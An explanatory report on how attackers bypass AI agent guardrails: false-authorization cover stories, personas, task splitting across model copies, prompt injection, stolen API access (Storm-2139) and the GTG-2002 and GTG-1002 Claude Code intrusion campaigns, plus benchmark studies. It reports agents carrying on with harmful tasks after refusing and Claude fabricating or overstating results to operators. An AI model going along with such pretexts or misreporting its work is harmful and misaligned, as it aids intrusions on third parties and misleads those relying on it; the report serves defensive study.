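# How attackers get past the guardrails of AI agents and then misuse the agents

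## What protects an AI agent from misuse, and why attackers start there

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks over many steps using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can only produce text on their own. The software around the model, known as the harness, turns it into an agent by supplying tools, memory and instructions. The harness runs each command the model writes, returns the result and starts the model again, until the task is done or someone stops it.

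Companies use agents to write software and maintain servers. The same abilities are useful for breaking into computer networks, and attackers have used agents for that since at least 2025. Developers expect this and protect their models with guardrails, which are all the measures meant to keep people from using an agent for harm. An attacker therefore has to get past the guardrails before using the agent against a target.

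### From answers to actions

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, can operate a remote web browser, run code in a terminal with limited network access and use outside services such as Google Drive, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). Anthropic's Claude Code, an agent for programmers, runs commands and changes files in their projects.

When a chatbot's safeguards fail, it produces harmful text. Someone still has to understand the text and act on it, which many people who could obtain it would be unable to do. An agent can do most of that work itself. A chatbot might explain where servers tend to keep their passwords, while an agent with access to the server can open the files and collect the passwords.

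Even without an attacker, one wrong step by an AI agent can do harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws on the company's internal incident log, which includes a case where an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote copies of code, and another where an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster.

This has changed what developers test. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that in agent scenarios, OpenAI grades the actions a model takes as well as its final response. An agent can run harmful commands and still end with a harmless message.

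### What each guardrail covers

Developers rely on several guardrails at once because some check a single action, some a conversation, and some the whole history of an account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists refusals by the model, classifiers around it, and offline detection of misuse. The harness often adds permission prompts.

**Trained refusal.** Models learn to refuse requests during training. For recent models, OpenAI has added simulated agent tasks to that training, some modelled on records of real use, so that the models learn to act safely as well as answer safely. In deciding whether to refuse, a model can consider the instructions, user messages, files and tool results that the harness has given it so far in the session. It normally can't see the user's other sessions or verify what the user says.

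Refusal is also a learned tendency, not a fixed rule, so a request that fails in one wording may succeed in another. OpenAI's tests therefore give an automated attacker a set number of attempts. The attacker adjusts its approach as the model answers, and succeeds if any attempt produces harmful help. This reflects real attacks fairly well, since a failed attempt does an attacker very little harm unless somebody is counting the failures.

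A **classifier** is a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks or flags those that look harmful. Much of its value comes from being separate, because wording that fools the model may not fool a second system with different training. OpenAI runs two classifiers in sequence on the messages in a conversation. The first is fast and checks whether the subject is sensitive, such as cybersecurity. If it is, a slower reasoning model compares the answer with a list of threats and can block it. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors patterns in the model's internal activity while it writes. If they suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the output until another check is complete.

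Any classifier will make some mistakes, and its developer chooses whether it more often misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately makes the classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5 block some harmless requests, and calls this buffer the "safety margin". A wider margin lets fewer harmful requests through but blocks more legitimate work.

With **permission prompts**, the harness asks the user to approve a command before running it. Each prompt covers one action, and its value depends on how carefully the user reads it. Users pay little attention. They approve 97% of the prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% stopped a clearly dangerous command, which is why Anthropic began replacing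 the prompts with an automated check in August 2026.

The automated check reads the user's messages and the agent's commands in the session to decide whether the user authorised the next action. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from the check so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, because they could contain hostile text.

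Permission prompts and the automated check protect users from an agent that acts against their wishes, but they do much less for a stranger whose network the user has decided to attack. A permission prompt asks the user to approve an action, and sometimes the user is the attacker. The automated check compares the agent's conduct with what the user wants. Anthropic has added some actions that the check should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside destination, but the user can leave the mode that uses the check or run the command by hand.

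**Account monitoring** is the developer's review of a user's activity across many requests, and it can lead to a ban. It is the guardrail best suited to catching misuse that is spread over days and that no single message reveals. SC Media reports that OpenAI uses both automated and human review, and considers how severe the activity is and whether the user repeats it.

The reviewers' findings can also inform the other layers. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which it switches on for accounts it judges to be higher risk. The model then refuses many requests it would accept from other accounts. OpenAI has also expanded the context its monitoring systems examine for the higher-risk accounts.

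Account monitoring is weak partly because much of it runs after the fact, when the agent may already have done some of the work. It also covers only activity that one company can connect to one person. OpenAI's description of the threat includes a user who combines individually permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools" into a harmful whole. This is task splitting, this report's term for dividing a harmful project into parts that each look harmless. It can work against any guardrail that covers only part of the project.

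Most of these layers disappear with an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run. The developer has no account to ban and no server on which to run a classifier. The model keeps any refusals it learned in training, but whoever runs it decides whether to add other safeguards.

### Compromise first, then use

Attackers misuse an agent in two stages. They first compromise it, which means getting it to do things its guardrails should prevent. They then use it, for example to search a network for weaknesses or to copy data out. According to the public catalogue of attack techniques kept by MITRE, an American research organisation, the operators in GTG-1002's 2025 campaign used personas and task splitting to get past the guardrails, and the agents then carried out intrusions with little human involvement. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's label for an actor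 it has found misusing AI.

Attackers start with the guardrails because a partly cooperative agent is of little use to them. Someone who wants a forbidden answer from a chatbot may need to succeed only once. But an intrusion is a series of different tasks, from finding a way in to collecting passwords and moving between machines, and a refusal at any one can hold up the rest. This is why developers worry most about techniques that work broadly. OpenAI pays particular attention to "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. In its draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, Anthropic similarly reasons that when harm takes several steps, a broad technique is more likely to cover all of them.

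In practice the stages overlap. Refusals and classifiers apply at each new step, so an attacker who is already inside a network may have to get past them again. Success in the first stage is also a poor guide to the damage in the second. Anthropic's scale gives the lowest rating to a jailbreak that provides nothing beyond what an attacker could get from existing tools, however thoroughly it defeats the safeguard.

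### The attacker's own account, or somebody else's agent

There are two routes to a compromised agent, and they put the attacker in quite different positions.

An attacker can become an agent's user by opening an account, or buying access to one, and then deceive the agent. This is usually done with a jailbreak, which is user input that gets a model to do what its guardrails should prevent. The agent supplies skill and labour, but it starts with no access to the victim's systems and has to break in from outside.

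An attacker can instead take over an agent that belongs to someone else, usually through prompt injection. This means hiding instructions in material the agent reads, which it then follows as if they came from its user. The user has done nothing wrong and is often the victim. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line of text in a CV telling the screening software to approve the candidate. The software may follow that instruction instead of treating it as part of the document. The result would be a bad shortlist, but an agent that can also send email and open company files could do much more harm.

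Usage of these terms varies. OpenAI calls it "direct" prompt injection when a user tries to override the developer's instructions, and "indirect" prompt injection when third-party content contains the hostile instructions. Under the definitions above, the direct kind is a form of jailbreak because the agent's user wrote the hostile text, and only the indirect kind, where an outsider wrote it, is prompt injection.

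Prompt injection works because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares the model to a "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program with special privileges that someone without them tricks into using them on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but the NCSC argues that language models are "inherently confusable" and that organisations should concentrate on limiting the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do. A language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

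An attacker who takes over an agent also gains the victim's access. The agent may already be inside the company network, with permission to open its files and run code. *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, a report by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, describes such agents as "strategically positioned pivot points" for an attack. The takeover can also last, because many agents read standing instructions, files or stored memories at the start of every session. Hostile text that ends up there can influence the agent long after the user has closed the document it came from.

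Which guardrails matter most depends on which of the two routes the attacker takes. Account monitoring matters a great deal against a malicious account holder, while permission prompts hardly matter. When an outsider hijacks an honest customer's agent, reviewing the customer's conduct reveals little, because the account has a clean history and the customer's own requests look normal. Permission checks are much more useful in this case, because the person answering them does not want the attack to succeed. Anthropic gives the example of a file containing instructions for an agent to send secret login data to an outside address. The automated check never reads the file, but it can still block the transfer because the user never asked for one.

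Some cases fall in between. An attacker who logs in with a customer's stolen details looks the same to the model as the customer, and can try jailbreaks from an account with a good reputation.

In 2026, agents also attacked outside systems during their developers' own tests, although nobody was misusing them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describe these incidents, which are a separate problem from misuse.

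### The same request from a tester and an intruder

Even with better training and sharper classifiers, an attacker could misuse an agent without clever wording, because a harmful request can look the same as a legitimate one. Suppose a company hires a security tester to find out whether outsiders could break into its servers. The tester asks an agent to scan them and list the services that are open to the internet. An intruder targeting the same company could ask for the same scan in exactly the same words, and the agent would run the same commands and get the same list. The tester has the company's permission and the intruder doesn't, but nothing in the conversation itself establishes that.

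A request to test a system's security is a dual-use request, one that a defender and an attacker could make in the same words. A tester can tell the agent about a real contract, but an intruder can falsely claim to own the target or have permission to test it. Such a claim is called a false authorization, and the model has no independent way to check it. Asking for proof doesn't solve the problem, since an attacker can invent a document just as easily. Accepting every claim would help intruders, but rejecting every claim would take a tool away from security testers while attackers looked for another.

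Anthropic's answer for Fable 5 is to sort requests by activity, since its classifiers cannot sort them by person. The company uses four categories:

- **Prohibited:** activities that offer attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware. The classifiers aim to block all of these.
- **High-risk dual use:** penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and the development of working exploits. Anthropic expects to block these too, until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.
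- **Low-risk dual use:** this includes scans of publicly accessible systems like the one above. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests, though a large share falls within the safety margin and gets blocked.
- **Benign:** everyday work such as installing security updates or analysing logs.

Anthropic is open about the cost. It describes the high-risk activities as part of the daily work of security professionals, and blocks them anyway.

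The other approach is to find out who is asking. OpenAI began doing this in February 2026 with a scheme described in its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By the time of its model GPT-5.5, OpenAI had three levels of access: standard safeguards for general use, more precise ones for verified defenders, and a more permissive version of the model for specialised work, with stronger verification and account controls. The level of access can greatly affect how many defensive tasks a model completes. On a set of tasks in which defenders build a trial exploit to confirm a weakness, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% without Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for defensive work, and 92% with it.

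Verifying users gives the developer information that it can't get from the request itself. But verification doesn't establish that a tester has permission to test a given target on a given day, and it makes verified accounts worth stealing. OpenAI's description of the threat includes both use outside an approved scope and compromised trusted identities.

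## From jailbroken chatbots to agents, 2023 to mid-2025

In 2023, most people who jailbroke a language model wanted it to write something forbidden, such as instructions for making a bomb. Researchers therefore measured safety by sending a chatbot a list of harmful questions, usually one at a time, and counting how many it answered. A model that refused nearly all of them was considered safe.

This test was narrow even for chatbots, because a model that refuses a single question may comply over a longer conversation. Cisco was still testing refusals over several turns in 2026. The test also gave the model no tools, although ChatGPT could already search the web and run code for millions of users. Pelrine and colleagues reported in 2023 that function calling, the feature that lets a model operate tools, could make GPT models easier to jailbreak. A broad test of agents working for a malicious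 user did not appear until 2024.

### AgentHarm

*AgentHarm* (2024), by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, is a set of 110 tasks, or 440 with variations, in 11 categories including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. The team came mostly from Gray Swan AI, a security company, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Each task requires two to eight tools, which the agent usually has to use in a particular order because each step depends on the result of the last. The tools are simulated, so the agent can't send real emails or move real money. The requests are openly malicious rather than dual-use, so a model that complies can't have mistaken them for legitimate ones.

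The benchmark records how often an agent refuses, but its main measure is a harm score, the share of a task's checks that the agent passes, such as whether a message went to the right person. The researchers chose this measure because some jailbreaks leave a model less capable. If they counted only refusals, such a jailbreak would rate as a success even if the agent then did the task badly. Every harmful task also has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, which shows how well the agent works when it has no reason to refuse.

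The team tested 15 models, first with the plain request and then with one jailbreak written for chatbots and slightly adapted for agents. Six of them show the range:

| Model | Refused, plain request | Harm score, plain request | Refused, with jailbreak | Harm score, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.4% | 13.6% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 13.5% | 16.7% | 68.7% |
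| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.4% | 15.7% | 3.5% | 56.1% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 82.2% | 0.0% | 80.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.7% | 11.1% | 90.5% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 91.2% | 4.3% | 92.0% | 4.3% |

Mistral Large 2 hardly needed a jailbreak. A single jailbreak undid most of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals while barely reducing its performance. It scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it accepted and 82.0% on the harmless versions. This matters to an attacker as much as the refusal rate, because an agent must still work properly to be misused once its guardrails are bypassed. The jailbreak failed on Claude 3 Haiku and on the largest Llama model, which was also a poor agent and scored only 38.6% on the harmless tasks.

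A plain instruction to refuse malicious requests helped some models a great deal. It raised GPT-4o's refusal rate from 48.9% to 82.6%. The rate stayed high under the jailbreak, although nobody had tuned the jailbreak to overcome that instruction. But with the jailbreak added, Mistral Large 2 went back to refusing nothing.

To see whether tools made the difference, the team rewrote 76 of the tasks as requests that a chatbot could answer in text. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of these and 50.0% of the agent versions. The gap was small for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which refused 95.5% and 88.6%, but under the jailbreak its refusal rates fell to 72.7% and 29.5%. The two sets of requests were similar but not identical, so some of the gap may come from the wording.

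Andriushchenko and colleagues call the tasks proxies for harm. The imitation tools are easier to use than real ones, and the simulated user sends only one message, in English. A high score therefore shows that an agent is willing to attempt harmful tasks and has basic competence, but not that it could break into a company.

### The same model in a browser

In the same month, a second group, mainly from Carnegie Mellon University and Scale AI, tested whether refusals learned in chat would hold when a model operated a web browser. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) reported that these refusals were easily bypassed. The conference version, *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (2025), gave fuller results.

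The researchers wrote 100 harmful behaviours, each in a chat version and a browser version. For example, a chatbot might be asked to draft a deceptive email, and an agent might be asked to write it in a webmail page and send it. Most of the behaviours ran on 40 imitation websites. The researchers counted the agent's attempts, whether or not they succeeded.

Without a jailbreak, GPT-4o attempted 12% of the behaviours as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent. The agent built on GPT-4 Turbo attempted 67%, while those built on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 attempted only 11% and 10%. When people reworded the requests that the agents had refused, the totals rose to 98% for GPT-4o, 63% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 40% for Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4o also judged most of the behaviours. Manual checks found errors in both directions, but too few to explain the 62-point gap between GPT-4o's chatbot and agent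 results.

Kumar and colleagues then tested which part of the agent caused the drop. In one test they gave the chatbots dummy tools, and in another they put a very long web page before each harmful request. The tools made little difference, and the long page weakened only Gemini's refusals. The large drop appeared in the complete agent.

The logs show that in some runs the agent apologised and declined the task, then carried on with it. One agent wrote several refusals in a row before it started filling in the form. In a chat, the model gets another chance to comply only if the user tries again, but a harness may restart the model itself after a refusal.

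Other groups found the same pattern in 2025. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), Chiang and colleagues built a web agent that failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, all of which the underlying model refused in chat. Saha and colleagues found that putting a model inside a coding agent made jailbreaks succeed 1.6 times as often on average.

### What later tests found

Models have changed considerably since GPT-4o, and developers now report agent refusals separately. Some models still comply with harmful requests more often as agents than in chat, while in others the gap has narrowed. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gives an answer rate of zero for harmful chat requests and 17.0, apparently a percentage, for AgentHarm. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the rates are 7% in chat and 14% on AgentHarm with reasoning mode on, and 5% and 4% with it off. xAI's *Grok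 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes the model as refusing "almost all" harmful chat requests and "most" of AgentHarm. The chat and agent tests use different requests, so their results are only loosely comparable.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared five open-weight models' responses to matched requests with and without tools, looking only at the harmful requests each model had refused in chat. Given tools, the models made unsafe tool calls on 10% (Command R) to 52% (Qwen3-14B) of these requests. Adding safety reminders to the instructions reduced these calls in all five models but did not eliminate them.

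Newer models also still refuse some requests in words after carrying them out. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six leading models simulated workplace tools, asked for data the models should not fetch, and scored their words and actions separately. All six sometimes refused in their final message after making the forbidden tool call. When instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 had already made such a call in 79% of the cases where it refused, compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

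Under neutral instructions, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. But Claude used no tools at all in 74% of its runs. In runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. The standard was also strict, since in most of the simulated workplaces any use of a data tool counted as a violation. Cartagena and Teixeira then tested their own enforcement software, which blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the tools' output. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, but less data leaked.

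*SEAM* (2026) also shows that an agent can look safe because it does little. It tests computer-use agents on tasks whose harm is visible only on the screens the agents pass through. The proprietary models took the harmful action in at most 3.6% of runs, and the other models in 17.5% to 91.6%. But three of the five proprietary set-ups finished only 24% to 66% of the harmless versions of the tasks. One configuration of GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.2% for harm largely because it ran out of steps in 93% of the harmful runs.

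*It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) reports that several open phone-operating agents never refused a misuse task. The commercial agents refused mainly in response to open malice, such as threats, and mostly missed harm hidden behind an ordinary-looking action. Some agents accepted a task at the first step and refused partway through, so testing only the opening reply would have missed those refusals.

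*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) reports 800 runs in which eight models were given offensive security tasks, the case closest to real intrusions. Six of the models refused 5% or less of their runs. GPT-5.2 refused 62 of its 100 runs, but it had identified the target as a live system before only 13 of those refusals. It mostly refused because of the type of task, and refusing on that basis would stop an authorised tester as readily as an intruder.

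A harness can also make a model safer. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares models with and without harnesses for scientific work. Under an automated jailbreak, a chemistry harness called CACTUS raised GPT-5.2's refusals from 10% to 40% and cut the attack's success rate from 56% to 36%. With GPT-6 Luna, a harness called DrugAgent cut explicit refusals from 46.0% to 8.7%, but the rate of harmful answers also fell, from 2.7% to 1.3%. Refusal rates alone may therefore not show whether a harness has made a model more or less safe.

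### Why refusal may not carry over

Kumar and colleagues suggested, as one explanation, that refusal training mostly used short requests, whereas an agent also receives web pages and a record of its earlier actions. They also thought the training included few of the harmful acts that agents can perform. In some of these acts, such as repeated attempts to log in to someone else's account, each click looks harmless and only the series does damage.

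If that is right, training on agent tasks should help, and OpenAI has since added simulated agent tasks to its training. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses legitimate requests more often.

Models still seem to recognise harm when they have tools. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) ran AgentHarm tasks on eight open-weight models and could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones by examining the models' internal activity when tools were present. However, the models needed a much stronger internal signal of harm to refuse when they had tools than in chat, where a fairly weak signal was enough.

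The researchers also added the parts of an agent one at a time. Telling the models to behave as agents had almost no consistent effect. Showing them the relevant tools lowered refusal rates in all eight models, even when they were told to reply in ordinary text, and telling them to use the tools lowered the rates further. The total drop ranged from 15.5 percentage points for Gemma 4 12B to 84.4 for Llama 3.1 8B, which went from refusing 94% of requests to refusing 10%.

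This conflicts with the 2024 finding that tools alone made little difference. The two studies tested different sets of models, and Kumar and colleagues used dummy tools, while the later study provided the functions each harmful task required. The later study also used different methods to score most of its chat and tool conditions. Nobody has yet run both designs on the same models, so it is still unclear what effect the tools themselves have.

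Gupta and colleagues also examined the internal activity of their five models and found a pattern linked to refusal in chat. In four of the five, the pattern was weaker when tools were available. Unsafe tool calls were more likely when it was weaker. But restoring the pattern to its chat level prevented only a minority of unsafe calls in most models, and mainly by stopping the model from using tools at all. Something else must also be contributing, and no published study has identified it.

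### Models that are each safe alone

Even if developers closed the gap completely, so that an agent refused every harmful request it would refuse in chat, attackers could still misuse it. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) had already shown this with an attacker who splits a project between two models. The attacker gives only harmless-looking parts to a strong model that reliably refuses harmful requests, and gives the rest to a weaker model that seldom refuses.

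The main experiment tested whether models could produce working code with a deliberate security flaw, across 300 test cases. Claude 3 Opus alone never succeeded, because it refused. Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model, seldom refused but wasn't capable enough, and succeeded in about 3% of cases at best. Together they succeeded in 43%. In a second experiment, on 130 hacking scripts, the best pair of models succeeded in 22% of cases, compared with 11% for the weaker model in that pair alone.

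The size of the gain depends on the weaker model. Mistral 7B completed 24% of the flawed-code tasks alone and 50% with help from Claude 3 Opus. Jones and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge instead of security experts, and a model wrote the test cases, so the exact rates are less reliable than the finding that combining models raises success. Success generally rose with the ability of either model, so they expected the problem to grow.

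In this arrangement, the strong model answers ordinary questions and produces nothing harmful, so the attacker doesn't need to jailbreak it and its classifiers have nothing to block. The rest of the project runs on the attacker's own computer, where the developer can't see it. The paper cites a theoretical argument by Glukhov and colleagues (2023) that no refusal mechanism can guarantee safety when harmless parts add up to a harmful whole. The paper's own experiments showed that harmless parts could be combined this way using models available to anyone at the time.

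### Storm-2139 and the sale of access

Criminals, meanwhile, had found they could divide the work among themselves. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified defendants in a US federal court in Virginia, and in February 2025 it named four of them, from Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes the four as central to a network it calls Storm-2139.

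According to Microsoft, members of the network collected customers' login details from public sources and used them to log in to the customers' accounts with AI services. These included Azure OpenAI, which gives Microsoft's cloud customers access to OpenAI's models (Claims Journal, 2025). The members then altered what the services could do, bypassing the safeguards, and resold access with detailed instructions for producing harmful content. Buyers mostly made sexual images, often of celebrities who had not consented.

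Microsoft sorts the network into three roles. "Creators" wrote the tools for abusing the services. "Providers" adapted the tools and supplied them to customers, often at several levels of service and price. "Users" made the images. These users could buy access without knowing how to defeat a safeguard or having an account of their own. The accounts were stolen, so a ban would hurt the real owner while the seller looked for another set of stolen details.

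The court let Microsoft seize a website the network depended on. After the filings became public in January 2025, members speculated about each other's identities, and some posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. Others wrote to the lawyers to blame fellow members. The sender of one email claimed that a single service for sharing stolen access had more than 3,500 users. Nobody has confirmed that figure, and the sender had a reason to accuse a rival.

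This account comes from Microsoft, the plaintiff. The company also said it had identified two members in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations. It said it was preparing referrals to law enforcement in the US and elsewhere. The buyers in this case wanted pictures, and Microsoft mentions no agents, but others later also traded in stolen AI keys.

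## The first documented campaigns, July to November 2025

In August and November 2025, Anthropic published the first detailed accounts of attackers running an AI agent against real victims. In both cases, the attackers used Claude Code themselves rather than hijacking someone else's agent. One attacker was a criminal who stole data and demanded money to keep it private. The other was a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state. Both falsely told the agent that they were carrying out authorized security tests. The group also split its attacks into small tasks and built software to manage them.

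### A false pretext in the standing instructions

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) calls the criminal GTG-2002. In about a month, the campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal scanned devices connected to the internet, searched public sources and targeted whatever looked vulnerable, regardless of sector.

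Claude Code took part from the first scans to the ransom notes. It scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways staff use to reach a company network from outside, and sorted the results by country and technology. During the break-ins it found important servers and extracted login details. It disguised malicious programs as ordinary Microsoft software and created new disguises when the first ones failed. The data it copied included bank details, patient information, social security numbers and export-controlled documents.

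This criminal threatened to publish the stolen data, rather than encrypting the victims' files and selling the key as ransomware gangs usually do. Claude Code read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that quoted each victim's figures. It also drew up "profit plans" with other ways to make money, such as selling the data or blackmailing the people named in it. The demands in the notes ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, although Anthropic writes elsewhere in the report that some were higher. Anthropic doesn't mention whether anyone paid.

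The false authorization was in Claude Code's file of standing instructions, which programmers normally use to explain how a project works and how they like things done. The criminal used this file to claim to be testing network security under official support contracts, describe preferred methods of attack, and explain how to rank targets.

Once the cover story was in the file, the criminal didn't have to repeat it. In every session, Claude Code had already been told that the user had permission before it received a request to scan a network. The claim also arrived through the channel the harness provides for the user's genuine instructions. This was not prompt injection, because the file belonged to the person running the agent.

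How much the file contributed is unclear. Anthropic describes it as a guide to the user's preferences and attributes many of the tactical and strategic decisions to Claude Code itself. The report also includes simulated documents. In one, a session summary records that the user has bypassed safety measures and turned off confirmations, and lists extortion among the aims. Another describes the work as a security assessment and, a line later, gives its purpose as extortion. If the real sessions looked like this, the agent continued even though the criminal purpose was stated openly, which is a worse failure than believing a plausible cover story. But these documents are Anthropic's reconstructions, not logs, so they can't establish whether that happened.

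Anthropic banned the accounts and shared technical details with partners. It also began developing a classifier and a second method to detect this type of activity.

### GTG-1002's two deceptions

A month after that report came out, Anthropic detected a larger operation. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations, including major technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

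Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, gave more details when he testified before Congress under oath in December 2025. In his written statement, included in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he said that most of the attempted intrusions failed.

The group first used role-play to deceive Claude. The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be using Claude for defensive testing. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic instead says the operators told Claude that it was itself an employee of such a firm.

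Either version exploits the dual-use problem. An attacker who claims to be a tester asks for something the model's training permits, but lies about the one fact that would make the request forbidden, and the model can't check that fact.

The second deception was task splitting. The operators had Claude scan for weaknesses, check whether logins worked and extract database records as separate jobs, without telling it how the jobs were connected. Each job can be part of someone's ordinary work.

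GTG-1002 divided the work among separate copies of the same model, each of which saw only part of it. Unlike the attacker in the 2024 experiments by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, the group did not need a second, weaker model.

The operators automated this by building what Anthropic calls a framework, in effect their own harness around Claude Code. It assigned tasks to the copies of Claude, recorded each attack's progress, collected the results and used them to choose the next request. It also connected Claude to hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to other software. Most of the tools were open-source programs that legitimate security testers use, including network scanners and password crackers. The code the group wrote itself mainly connected these tools.

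Some copies of Claude must have seen more than a single harmless-looking task, because Anthropic also describes Claude as an orchestrator that broke attacks into tasks for other copies of itself and kept track of operations over several days. The role-play was probably most useful with those copies, because a plan for attacking a network can look much like a plan for testing one. Anthropic hasn't published the exchanges, so outsiders can't tell how often the operators needed both deceptions, or how often Claude refused.

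### The six phases

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases:

| Phase | What Claude did | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Very little | Entered the targets and supplied the cover story |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped the targets' systems and noted possible weaknesses | Very little |
| 3. Finding a way in | Tested the weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and reported what worked | Approved the break-in |
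| 4. Moving through the network | Collected login details and found out which systems they opened | Reviewed the logins and approved access to the most sensitive systems |
| 5. Collecting data | Searched databases, extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved the final selection |
| 6. Documentation | Kept records of the attack throughout | Used the records to resume work or hand it over |

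In the second phase Claude worked on several targets at once and kept separate records for each. It catalogued hundreds of services. In one of the successful intrusions it mapped the victim's entire internal network and picked out the most valuable systems, including databases.

Claude worked most independently in the fifth phase. At one technology company, it queried the databases, extracted data and identified which data was proprietary. The cover story fits this phase least well, because a tester may copy a few records to prove that a weakness is real but has little reason to rank a client's secrets by their value to an intelligence service.

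The records from the sixth phase let an operator resume an interrupted attack without reconstructing what had happened. Anthropic also found evidence that GTG-1002 passed its access to other teams once it had the information it wanted. Those teams could have continued without Claude, so banning the accounts would not necessarily have removed the intruders from the victims' networks.

### What the operators still decided

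Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It gives two examples of how the time was divided.

In the first, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a weakness, writing and testing code to exploit it, and producing a report. An operator then spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the attack. Claude then broke in and started exploring the internal network.

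The second example took Claude two to six hours and an operator five to twenty minutes. Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, extracted account information, created a hidden account for later access, downloaded the results and sorted them. The operator then reviewed Claude's summary and approved the final selection of data. The theft had largely happened before this review, whereas in the first example the operator decided whether to break in at all.

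The human operators chose the victims, when to move from scouting to attacking, and what was worth taking. Anthropic estimates they made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. If the shorter jobs also had the shorter reviews, operators supplied about 3% to 5% of the working time in the two examples. Anthropic attributes much more of the total effort to them overall, 10% to 20%, but the examples cover only two kinds of job.

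The 80% to 90% figure refers to tactical work in the full report, to the campaign as a whole in the shorter announcement, and to the campaign's tasks in Graham's testimony. Anthropic hasn't explained how it counted. The figure appears to leave out building the framework, which Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described as the hardest part and the work of humans. Klein said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the operation would have taken a team of about ten without AI. Graham gave the same number as a preliminary estimate, with one operator managing the work.

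Part of Anthropic's evidence for autonomy is the speed of the requests. At its peak the group sent thousands, often several per second, which is faster than a person could type. (The announcement first said "thousands of requests per second", which Anthropic corrected the next day.) This speed proves that software was sending the requests, but an ordinary script could do that too. Stronger evidence is that Claude took in far more data than it wrote out, which suggests that it was analysing stolen material itself and not writing explanations for a human to follow.

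Claude also frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. It reported login details that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. According to Graham, it reported successes that had not happened. The operators therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

If every result needed careful checking, the few minutes of review in the timing examples don't seem like enough after several hours of work. The operators may have spent more time checking than the examples show, or they may have accepted some errors. Anthropic doesn't give an error rate.

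### How Anthropic noticed

Only the attackers had a complete view of the campaign while it was running. Each copy of Claude received its own task, the cover story and whatever its tools returned. The framework held the whole plan, but it ran on the attackers' side, where Anthropic had no access to it. Anthropic did have the requests that the framework sent to Claude.

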